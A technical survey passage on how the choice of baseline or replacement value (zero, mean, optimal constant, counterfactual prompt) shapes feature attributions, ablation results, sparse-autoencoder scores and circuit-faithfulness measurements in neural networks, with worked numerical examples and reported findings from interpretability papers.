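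Either method can mislead an audit for discrimination when used alone. Independent replacement can make a model appear not to use a person's sex when it infers sex from other entries. Conditional replacement can give credit to sex in a model that uses only occupation, because men and women tend to have different occupations. Conditional replacement also usually requires a second model to estimate which values go together, and errors in that model affect the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two methods give identical credits if the features are statistically independent, so the choice between them matters most for data with strong correlations, such as images.

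*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a compromise. The analyst sets the kept features, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but lets the change spread to other features through their causal relations in the real world. In the example, if x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal to 1, and each feature gets a credit of 0.25. If x₁ causes x₂, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. This method requires the analyst to know which feature causes which.

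### Inputs on which the model is undecided

A grey square looks uninformative to people, but a baseline used to explain a model should arguably be uninformative for the model. This is the argument for using an input that leaves the model's output undecided. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) distinguishes baselines that are uninformative for people, for the data and for the model, and notes that researchers had proposed hardly any of the last kind.

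The advice to use a baseline with a score near zero is an early version of the idea, but it is too weak for a classifier with many classes. A photograph of an elephant may score near zero for "killer whale" because the model is certain that it shows an elephant. The maximum-entropy baseline uses the probabilities of all the classes. Their entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of class c. With two classes and natural logarithms, a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and an even split has the maximum of 0.69. The method searches for an input whose entropy is as high as possible. To keep the search affordable, the experiments considered only images of a single uniform value, and such a baseline has the usual blind spot for pixels that match it.

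In a two-class model, an undecided output is a probability of 0.5, not one near zero. If the baseline gives this output and the real input gives 0.9, the credits add up to 0.4. They explain why the model favours one class over the other, which is often what people want to know.

Liu and colleagues raise two objections to choosing a baseline by its score. First, an input that people find neutral may not score near zero, as with the function x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0. Second, several inputs may score exactly zero, as with x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at x = 1, 2 and 3. The choice among these three doesn't affect the credit, though, because a single feature always receives the whole change in output. With two or more features, the choice can change how much credit each one receives.

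Suppose a classifier's score is the strength of the cat features in a picture minus the strength of the dog features. A picture of a cat, with strengths of 5 and 0, scores 5. A blank picture, with strengths of 0 and 0, and a picture of a cat and a dog, with strengths of 5 and 5, both score 0, which leaves the model undecided.

| Undecided baseline (cat, dog) | Credit to cat features | Credit to dog features |
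|---|---|---|
| Blank picture (0, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Cat and dog together (5, 5) | 0 | 5 |

The presence of a cat explains the model's output of "cat" when the baseline is the blank picture, but the absence of a dog explains it when the baseline is the crowded picture. The model's output for the crowded picture is undecided because the picture contains evidence for every answer, and entropy can't distinguish this from a lack of evidence.

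An even split is also a questionable way to represent ignorance when some answers are much more common than others. If a disease affects one patient in a hundred, a doctor who knows nothing about a patient should put the chance at 1%, so a model's output of 50% reflects strong evidence of the disease.

### Setting the prediction instead of the input

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) specify which prediction should count as uninformative, an equal probability for every class, instead of choosing a baseline input. An algorithm then changes the image until the model's prediction approaches that target.

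The algorithm first finds the shortest path from the model's actual prediction to the even one, using the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. If each probability is replaced by its square root, this path is an arc of a circle. With two classes, the path from certainty to an even split passes through 85% at its midpoint, whereas a straight line would pass through 75%. The algorithm then alters the image in small steps so that the prediction follows this path. It adds up the slopes of the class score along the way, as integrated gradients does along its straight line. Two further terms keep the changes to the image smooth.

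The method still has an input baseline, which is the image at which the algorithm stops. Apart from numerical error, the credits add up to the difference in the model's output between the real image and this one. The prediction for the stopping image is often not evenly spread across the classes. For the network ResNet-50, with no limit on the size of each step, the remaining gap from an even prediction averaged 2.4 on a logarithmic scale, about the same as if the model had split its prediction evenly among 88 of the 1,000 classes. The standard version limits the step size, which tends to widen the gap.

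Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on about 1,000 photographs and six networks. Their tests start from a blurred copy of a photograph and restore its pixels in order of the credit the explanation gives them. One score is higher when the model's confidence returns quickly and in step with the share of credit restored. FRInGe had the highest average on this score for five of the six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for integrated gradients and 0.577 for BlurIG, a method whose path runs from a blurred copy to the original. On a test that depends only on the order of the pixels, BlurIG won, with 0.563 to FRInGe's 0.492. They suggest that BlurIG may have benefited because the test uses blurring to remove information.

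Expected gradients, with eight random baselines per photograph, differed little from ordinary integrated gradients in this comparison. For all six networks, it did slightly worse on the first score, where the test restored pixels, and slightly better when the test removed them.

The FRInGe results are weaker evidence for undecided baselines than they appear. Without its two smoothing terms, the method still moved the image toward the same even prediction along the same kind of route, but it scored only 0.399 on ResNet-18 and did worse than integrated gradients on five of the six networks. Much of the advantage therefore depends on how the image changes along the way. In one example with neither smoothing nor the Fisher–Rao correction to the steps, the model's prediction became far less certain, which made the image close to neutral for the model, but a person would still see almost the same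 picture.

FRInGe is also slower than integrated gradients, taking between 5 and 22 times as long across the six networks. An explanation took 55 seconds on ResNet-18 and 319 seconds on the larger ResNet-152. On four of the networks, its explanations were also more sensitive to small changes in the photograph.

A faster variant uses only two categories, the explained class and all other classes combined. An even split between them would be 50–50, but Martino and Tschiatschek use 1/1,000 and 999/1,000 to match an even split over all 1,000 classes. Whether a model counts as undecided therefore depends on how the analyst groups the possible answers.

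### The nearest undecided input

The 2025 guidelines by Morasso and colleagues require a baseline to lie within the range of the data and on the decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of 0.5. The baseline should be the closest such point to the input under study.

The search starts from a real example. If the model favours class A, the algorithm moves the example towards a randomly chosen member of class B, and vice versa. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches 0.5, where the search stops. Because every step moves towards a real example, the search tends to find parts of the boundary that run between the classes rather than remote parts without data. After many searches, the analyst picks the nearest point found.

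Morasso and colleagues tested this on four artificial datasets: two with two features, one with three, and 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. On the two-feature data, their boundary matched the one computed by an established exact method. With the nearest boundary point as the baseline, integrated gradients gave only positive credits in the examples they show. A distant boundary point, or a baseline outside the data, gave both positive and negative credits. They explain that a long path can cross the boundary several times and pick up slopes unrelated to the input.

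Morasso and colleagues treat the positive credits as a mark of a good baseline, but such credits can arise whether or not every feature supports the prediction. Suppose a model's score is x₁ + x₂, with the boundary at zero, and the input is (3, −1). The score is 2, and most people would say that x₁ supports the predicted class and x₂ counts against it. A baseline of (0, 0) gives credits of 3 and −1, but the nearest boundary point, (2, −2), gives 1 and 1. For any weighted sum, the nearest boundary point divides the credit in proportion to the squares of the weights, so every input gets the same shares. Morasso and colleagues do advise analysts to examine the slopes and the distances separately, which recovers the direction of each feature's effect but not what was special about the input.

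Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, arrived at a formula with the same property. They give credit to concepts, such as stripes, that correspond to directions in a network's activations. For the last layer of a two-class model with an undecided baseline, the credit is

cos²θ × (output − 0.5)

where θ is the angle between the concept's direction and the direction in which the output rises fastest. Because the cosine is squared, a concept that raises the output and one that lowers it equally strongly get the same credit. The formula holds for the nearest undecided point, and other undecided points can give different answers.

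Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only integrated gradients and only synthetic data. Their evidence that the explanations improve is a set of plotted examples, and they don't measure how well the credits predict the model's behaviour. The search for the boundary seems to work, at least on these datasets, but the case for using the boundary's nearest point as the baseline is much weaker.

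## Zero, mean and best-case constants inside a network

The choice between zero and an average also arises inside a network. In zero and mean ablation, researchers replace a component's activation with the same constant on every input, then run the later layers as usual.

In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each component adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later components read. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that setting a component's output to zero is therefore equivalent to deleting the component, while setting it to its mean is equivalent to replacing the component with a fixed bias. This makes zero an intuitive choice of constant, but training has adapted the later layers to the component's usual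 output. If that output is always close to 5, zero is simply a value those layers have never received from it.

Suppose a unit takes the values 4, 5 and 6 equally often, and a replacement costs the squared difference from the real value. Zero costs 16, 25 and 36, an average of 25.67. The mean, 5, costs 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. Zero ablation thus makes the unit look about 38 times as important as mean ablation does. For any constant c, the average cost is

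variance + (mean − c)²

which for zero is 0.67 + 25. The variance is the cost of losing the differences between inputs. The other term depends only on how far the constant is from the unit's usual value, and it can change which units seem to matter. A unit with the values −5, 0 and 5 costs 16.67 under either method. It looks less important than the first unit under zero ablation and 25 times as important under mean ablation.

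### Activations that hardly vary

Language models contain extreme cases of this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest and nearly the same for every input. In the open model LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged about 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median activation was about 0.2.

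Setting four of these activations to zero at one layer cut the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means instead left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did not lower accuracy.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. These are some of their results for perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (lower is better):

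| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Using the mean was harmless in every case, but using zero caused damage that ranged from slight to total. Owen and colleagues found nothing that clearly distinguishes the models that collapse from those that don't, so a researcher has to test each model.

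Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still describes them that way. LLaMA-3.2-3B, then, can't work without these activations, even though they carry almost no information about the input. Zero ablation supports the first claim and mean ablation the second. Zero ablation would therefore mislead a researcher looking for the components that process the input.

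### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later layers would have used. *Spoofing* inserts false information. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with other components' outputs in a way that never occurred in training.

They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Normally it gives the right label a probability of 1. Without the component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss would then be 0.69 in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1,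 and the loss is infinite.

The inserted value in this example is normal for the component, so keeping activations within their usual range does not prevent spoofing. Unusual values can also be harmless. Li and Janson note that the activations in a layer are so closely related that almost any replacement creates a combination the network has never produced, but this does no damage if later layers respond to the new value as they would to the old one.

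### The least damaging constant

Every replacement that ignores the input deletes all of the component's information, so Li and Janson look for the one that adds the least spoofing. Their method, optimal ablation, uses the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the original model's output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component held at the constant a, L is the loss, and E is the average over the inputs of a task. The average loss at a* is the optimal ablation gap.

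They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can have a smaller gap. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is held at a. If the researcher draws replacements at random without regard to the input, the average loss is the average of g over the values drawn, which can't be lower than the minimum of g, g(a*). For the unit with values 4, 5 and 6, g(4) = 1.67, g(5) = 0.67 and g(6) = 1.67. Drawing from the three at random gives an average loss of 1.33, twice the loss from always using 5. The proof doesn't apply to replacements that depend on the input, because they may leak useful information.

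In this example the mean is also the optimal constant. Li and Janson show that this holds generally when the loss is the squared error and the output depends linearly on the component. In other cases the mean can be a poor choice. Suppose a unit is −5 or 5 equally often and later layers use only its absolute value, so that the output is always 5. Replacing the unit with its mean of 0 gives an output of 0 and a squared error of 25, even though the unit's variation never affected the output. Holding it at 5 gives no error. Real networks have no exact formula for the optimal constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

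The comparison used GPT-2-small, a language model with 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". Each method ablated the 156 components one at a time. The last column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes activations from the same sentence with different names.

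| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, about 89% of the median component's zero-ablation gap is spoofing, because another constant deletes just as much information but produces a gap only 11% as large. Massive activations are unlikely to explain this, because Sun and colleagues found that in GPT-2 they occur only at the first position, which Li and Janson left unchanged.

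The correlation of 0.590 shows that zero ablation changed the ranking of the components considerably, so it did not inflate every gap by the same factor. Optimal ablation's higher correlation counts in its favour only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard, as Li and Janson believe.

Li and Janson also used an optimised constant in causal tracing, a method for finding where a model retrieves a fact. The researcher corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restores the original activations in a few layers, and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. The usual corruption is random noise. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers of GPT-2-XL at the last word recovered at most 20.2%. With the constant in place of the subject, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Li and Janson had trained the constant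 to make the restoration succeed, so some increase in the peak is expected. The drop in recovery around layers 15 to 23, from 7.0% to 1.7%, is stronger evidence, and it makes the fact look more localised than it does with noise.

### Whether "best performance" is the right question

Optimal ablation measures the best the model could have done on the task without the component. Li and Janson defend using the best case by comparing two replacements that are both independent of the input. If one does more damage, missing information can't explain the difference. This is a good argument if the aim is to measure how much the model uses a component's information, but a component's importance can mean other things, and they acknowledge that they have no entirely precise definition of it.

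Massive activations would have an optimal gap of almost zero, since replacing them with their means barely affects the model's performance. An engineer who plans to delete them without replacing them needs the result from zero ablation.

The gap also depends on how varied the task is. In the example with two inputs, suppose one input makes up 99% of the data and some constant leads the model to give 99% probability to that input's answer and 1% to the other. The average loss is then 0.056, compared with 0.69 when the inputs are equally common. The component performs the same computation in both cases, but replacing it with a constant does less damage when the right answer rarely changes.

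Optimisation may also find a constant that activates a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task, which would make the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson raise this possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. They don't test this. Their loss offers some protection because it compares the ablated model's predictions with the original model's rather than with the correct answers, so making the model more accurate than it was doesn't in itself reduce the loss.

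The optimal gap can also err in the other direction and overstate the effect of deletion. If a component always conveys exact information, there may be no value that later layers treat as "unknown", so even the best constant will spoof.

Another approach is to train the network so that zero means "no information". Dropout, a common technique, sets random activations to zero during training, and later layers learn to handle these zeros. However, the researcher then studies a different model, as when an image classifier is retrained on masked pictures. Li and Janson expect dropout to spread the same work over many components, which would make zero ablation more accurate but the network harder to interpret.

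### A formula for pruning

Engineers who prune a network, removing units to make it smaller and faster, also need a constant to put in each unit's place. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives an approximate best constant that requires no search:

c* = ( Σ hₛaₛ − Σ gₛ ) / Σ hₛ

Here aₛ is the unit's activation on example s, gₛ is the slope of the loss with respect to that activation, and hₛ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The formula comes from approximating the change in loss on each example as gₛ(c − aₛ) + ½hₛ(c − aₛ)² and finding the c that minimizes the total. It requires the sum of the curvatures to be positive. Because the approximation is local, the formula is most reliable when c is close to the real activations.

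If every slope is zero and every curvature is the same, c* is the mean. Suppose instead that the unit with values 4, 5 and 6 has curvatures of 1, 1 and 4 and slopes of zero. The constant becomes (4 + 5 + 24) / 6 = 5.5, because errors increase the loss most on the example where the value is 6.

Once the engineer has chosen a constant, they can remove the unit. If the next layer multiplies the unit's output by a weight of 2, adding 2 × 5.5 = 11 to that layer's bias gives the same result as holding the unit at 5.5.

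When pruning replaces units with their means, a natural rule is to remove the units that vary least, but Asiaee shows that this rule depends on the arbitrary scale of each unit's activation. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, an engineer can multiply a unit's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network computes the same function, but the unit's variance is 100 times as large. When Asiaee rescaled units at random, the sets of units that the variance rule kept in equivalent networks overlapped by 0.35, about as much as random sets would. Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights cancels the scaling, and this made the overlap perfect.

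These differences may not show up in a pruned model's accuracy. In Asiaee's test on a small vision transformer, further training brought every method to within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62%, even when the units to remove were chosen at random.

### The "loss recovered" score

The choice of constant can also set a headline number. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that the features are easier to interpret, and then rebuilds the activations from them. To check how much it has preserved, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how well it predicts text. A common score is the loss recovered:

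(H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the rebuilt activations, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, a perfect autoencoder scores 100% and one that always outputs zero scores 0%. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) use the same definition.

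Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.3 with the rebuilt activations, 12.0 with zeros and 5.0 with the mean activation. The autoencoder then scores 8.7 / 9 = 96.7% against zero and 1.7 / 2 = 85% against the mean. The scores differ because the same 0.3 increase in loss is compared with an increase of 9 from zeroing and 2 from using the mean. An autoencoder that ignored its input and always returned the mean would score 7 / 9 = 77.8% against zero.

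Changing the baseline can't change the ranking of autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model, because a lower H* always gives a higher score. It can change how autoencoders from different layers compare. Suppose that at another layer the rebuilt activations give a loss of 3.2, zeros give 6.0 and the mean again gives 5.0. This autoencoder scores lower than the first against zero (93.3% versus 96.7%) but higher against the mean (90% versus 85%).

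In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested an autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million features. It scored 98.2% against a baseline that set the residual stream to zero, but with its output inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They consider the comparison with compute more natural, because setting the residual stream to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction can score highly. They used the mean as the baseline for a separate measure, the error in the reconstructed activations.

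Massive activations may partly explain why setting activations to zero does so much damage. The perplexities for LLaMA-3.2-3B correspond to a loss of 1.98 for the intact model and 9.82 with only its massive activations set to zero. In a model like this, much of an autoencoder's score might come from reproducing a few constants.

Some researchers now use a baseline other than zero. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures recovery against the average activation of each batch of text, so its scores are not comparable with those from papers that use zero.

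### Erasing a concept

Researchers sometimes remove one concept from a model's activations without changing the rest. They find a direction that represents the concept, often by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and set every activation's coordinate along that direction to the same value. That value is usually zero, which removes the activation's whole component along the direction.

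Suppose the coordinates are 9 and 11 for two texts with the concept and 5 and 7 for two texts without it. Setting all four to zero removes the difference between the groups but puts every text well below the ones that lacked the concept. Setting them all to the mean, 8, also removes the difference, with an average squared change of 5 instead of 69. The extra 64 is the squared distance between zero and the mean. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that zero is not a meaningful default for activations. In one model, they found that projecting to zero produced nonsense, while using a class average kept the text coherent.

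Setting the coordinate to a value other than zero is an affine operation, meaning a linear one plus a constant. *Representation Surgery* (2024) defines affine concept erasure as an affine transformation after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. Many transformations do this, so researchers look for the one that changes the activations least.

The best replacement for a coordinate may not be a constant. In an example from *LEACE* (2023), the concept is a label of −1 or 1. One feature is an unrelated −1 or 1, and another is the sum of that feature and the label. Setting the sum to its mean, 0, erases the label with an average squared change of 2. Replacing the sum with the unrelated feature also erases the label, with a change of only 1. This is consistent with Li and Janson's proof because the replacement depends on the input, though not on the label.

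*MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection to zero is the least disruptive affine erasure when the activations have a mean of zero and their features are uncorrelated with equal variance. Zero and the mean are then the same constant, and without correlations the remaining features can't be used to rebuild any of what the projection removes.

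## Replacement activations taken from other prompts

Unlike zero and mean ablation, resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one that the component actually produced on a second prompt. Researchers usually call this counterfactual ablation when the second prompt differs from the first only in the information under study. The replacement removes only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of second prompt helps define the task being studied.

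### The indirect-object task

Much of the evidence comes from sentences like the one Li and Janson used, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The right completion is "John", the indirect object and the name that has appeared only once. Researchers score the model by its logit difference, which here is the logit (raw score) for "John" minus the logit for "Mary".

Suppose the logit difference is 4, and a researcher wants to know what one attention head contributes to it. The researcher runs the model on a sentence with random names, such as "When Tom and Lucy went to the store, Anna gave the apple to", and saves the head's activation at every word. The researcher then runs the model on the real sentence, replacing the head's activations with the saved ones and letting the later layers run as usual. If the new logit difference is 1, the replacement has removed 3 of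 the 4 points.

The two sentences share a template in which two people go to a store, someone gives away an apple, and the next word should be a name. An activation that carries only this shared information is the same in both runs, so overwriting it changes nothing. A head that only signaled that a name comes next would get no credit, even if the model could not do the task without it.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, also uses random names, but it replaces only the name of the giver and keeps both names in the first clause. The models read from left to right, so every activation before the changed name is identical in the two runs, and comparing them cannot show that any computation during the first clause is important. A third option is to swap the roles of the two names.

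| Source of the replacement | Names in the first clause | Which name occurs twice | That a name comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When Tom and Lucy …, Anna gave …" | removed | removed | kept |
| "When Mary and John …, Anna gave …" | kept | removed | kept |
| "When Mary and John …, John gave …" | kept | reversed | kept |
| Zeros | removed | removed | removed |

Activations from the swapped sentence add evidence for the wrong answer. If a head carried all the information about which name occurs twice, replacing its activation with one from a sentence with random names would reduce the logit difference from 4 to about 0. Using the swapped names instead would reduce it to about −4, making the head look twice as important.

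Mueller and colleagues observe that the counterfactual largely defines the task. They argue that with a random name in the second prompt, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one rather than producing the right name. Their benchmark therefore fixes which counterfactual goes with each sentence, so that research groups at least study the same task.

### What a shared variable name can hide

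Information that both prompts share may include an essential step of the task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while keeping nearly all of their weights at zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes circuits easier to trace. (A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, researchers claim, carries out a particular task.)

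In one task, the model has to continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and with "+=" if it holds a string. For a variable called "current", the circuit uses two attention heads. One copies the name "current" to the position where the code creates the set. The other, at the end of the prompt, attends to the position that carries this name and copies the variable's type from there.

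The prompts come in pairs, one with a set and one with a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, though the name varies between pairs. Replacing the name-copying head's activation with the one from the partner prompt therefore puts the same name back and has no effect. Gao and colleagues point out that this method would miss the name-copying part of the circuit completely. In their early experiments, it made good scores much easier to reach, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. A partner prompt with a different variable name should expose the missing step, because the final head would then be matching "current" against some other name.

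Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation instead, averaging over all the training data. Such an average removes the variable's name along with everything else particular to the prompt. An average over random-name sentences would keep the template, so "mean ablation" can refer to quite different baselines. They accept that their averages may be off-distribution, but expect this to make a circuit look worse more often than better. They also report that a stricter test, in which the supposedly irrelevant parts can take any value observed in training, was much harder to pass.

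### How far faithfulness scores move

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually replace the activations of everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. They call this the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2-small in 2023, used the ratio

faithfulness = (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model)

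and obtained 87%. At that rate, a logit difference of 4 would shrink to about 3.5. Their replacements were averages over about seven random-name sentences for each of 15 templates.

A year later, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured the same circuit in several other reasonable ways. It also compared the procedures of seven published studies and found that no two were the same.

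Some of their changes were to the baseline. When they took each replacement from a single random-name sentence instead of an average, the scores were lower. This fits the earlier example of a unit with the values 4, 5 and 6, where random draws gave twice the loss of the constant mean. Scores also rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences, perhaps because an average of only a few contains traces of particular names.

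The score also depended on whether whole components or individual connections were replaced. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between components, but they tested it by replacing whole components, so every later component received the replacement. Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections, which lets a component send its real activation to one later component and the replacement to another. When they did this only at the word positions that the circuit specifies, which is the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. A circuit that scores 120% favors "John" more strongly than the full model does, which makes it a poor copy of the model, so that score would not be an improvement on 87%.

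The result even depended on whether the scores were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 4, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Dividing first gives 200% and 50%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores when they divided first.

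The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average, but not on many individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model hardly prefers either name.

### When the right circuit depends on the replacement

Miller and colleagues tested whether these differences are only errors in measuring a circuit that exists regardless. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so they knew exactly how it works. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

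One connection in this model, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character. The third character is in third position in every prompt, so resample ablation replaces this information with an exact copy, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection becomes part of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues had earlier treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and used it to evaluate three automatic search methods, but none fully recovered it. All three methods relied on resample ablation or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues evaluated them against the resample circuit, after adapting two of them to work with connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

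The same problem affects the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness as

f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )

where m is the logit difference for the circuit C, for the full model N, or for a model ∅ in which they have replaced everything. As in the "loss recovered" score, the baseline sets the zero point. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and their score is roughly the average distance between f and 1, so 0 is best.

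The connections were chosen with a fast approximation that multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2-small, the score (lower is better) was 0.03 with counterfactual replacements, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Randomly chosen circuits scored 0.75. Counterfactual replacements beat means in all 11 combinations of model and task, although the margin was sometimes small, as with Qwen-2.5 on the same task (0.15 against 0.18).

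This is weaker support for counterfactual ablation than it seems, because the benchmark also uses counterfactual replacements to score the circuits. Mueller and colleagues say they expected the result, both for this reason and because counterfactual pairs isolate the relevant difference more precisely. One of their tests avoids the problem by using a model trained to contain a known circuit. The score is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual replacements 0.73. The reversal is slight, and a more careful approximation with counterfactual replacements reached 0.81, so means are not clearly better. But the large advantage of counterfactual replacements on GPT-2-small seems to come mostly from using the same kind of replacement in the search and in the test.

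### A different question or a broken model

In the compiled transformer, both circuits are correct. Zero ablation finds the parts of the model needed for the whole task, including working out positions, while resample ablation finds the parts needed once the positions are given. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues likewise suggest using zero ablation to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation to isolate the choice between names.

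Using zero as the replacement works only if later layers respond to zero as they would to missing information. Suppose a unit outputs 6 when Mary's name occurs twice, 4 when John's does, 5 in sentences with random names, and 0 in text where no name is expected next. Replacing 6 with 5 removes the information about which name to choose. Replacing it with 0 also removes the expectation of a name, so the model might predict an ordinary word such as "the". The larger drop in performance then correctly measures the combined effect of losing both.

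Now suppose the unit outputs about 5 in all other text as well, so no text gives the later layers a 0. Performance may again drop a lot, but now because of spoofing rather than missing information, much as when Owen and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA-3.2-3B to zero.

If the question has changed, the researcher has to decide which question to ask and report the choice. If the replacement has broken the model, the result should not count as evidence about the component's task at all. The ablated model's output can help to distinguish the two. A model that has lost only the information about which name occurs twice should score "Mary" and "John" about equally. If it strongly prefers "Mary", or predicts a word that fits neither sentence, the replacement has probably inserted something false. (Swapped names are meant to produce a preference for "Mary".)

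### Finding backup heads

Ablating one part of a model can also cause other parts to take over its function. In GPT-2-small, three main attention heads normally copy the right name to the output, and eight known backup heads take over when they are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating only the main heads would therefore make them look much less important than they are.

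Gong and colleagues tested how well different methods can find the eight backups among the 141 remaining heads. The score is again the probability that a true case, here a backup, ranks above another head. The simplest method ablates each head on its own and ranks the heads by how much the output changes. It scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with activations drawn at random from other prompts, 0.699 with random noise of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with mean ablation. (The random activations came from any prompt and any word position, so this was not counterfactual ablation.)

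Their own method measures the effect of ablating each head, both in the intact model and after removing the three main heads, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. With the same four replacements, in the same order, it scored 0.941, 0.961, 0.963 and 0.974.

Single ablation's scores depend on the baseline here, but the low ones are not necessarily mistakes. A backup that does little in the intact model should rank low on a test of what matters in that model. For the same reason, mean ablation's higher score doesn't show that it measures importance in the intact model better than zero ablation does.

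The two-step method may be stable because of the subtraction. Suppose zeroing an irrelevant head does 4 units of damage because the later layers can't handle a zero, and does the same damage after the main heads are removed, so its growth is 0. A backup whose effect rises from 0.1 to 2 has a growth of 1.9 and ranks higher, although single ablation would rank it far below the irrelevant head. This explanation requires the unwanted damage to be about the same in both conditions, which Gong and colleagues did not test directly.

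A control experiment tested whether any equally severe disturbance would reveal the backups. It used 16 sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets because they best matched the main heads in depth and in how much their removal damaged the model. With these sets in place of the main heads, the average score fell to 0.40, so general damage to the model does not explain the result. But the evidence comes from one small model with eight known backups, and a high score does not guarantee that the top-ranked heads are all known backups. With zero ablation, only four of the method's top eight heads were.

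### Zero ablation with mean ablation as a check

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied whether a circuit is specific to one task or would turn up for any task. They used six tasks, including addition and science questions, and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they used two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to look for circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and circuits made of individual neurons.

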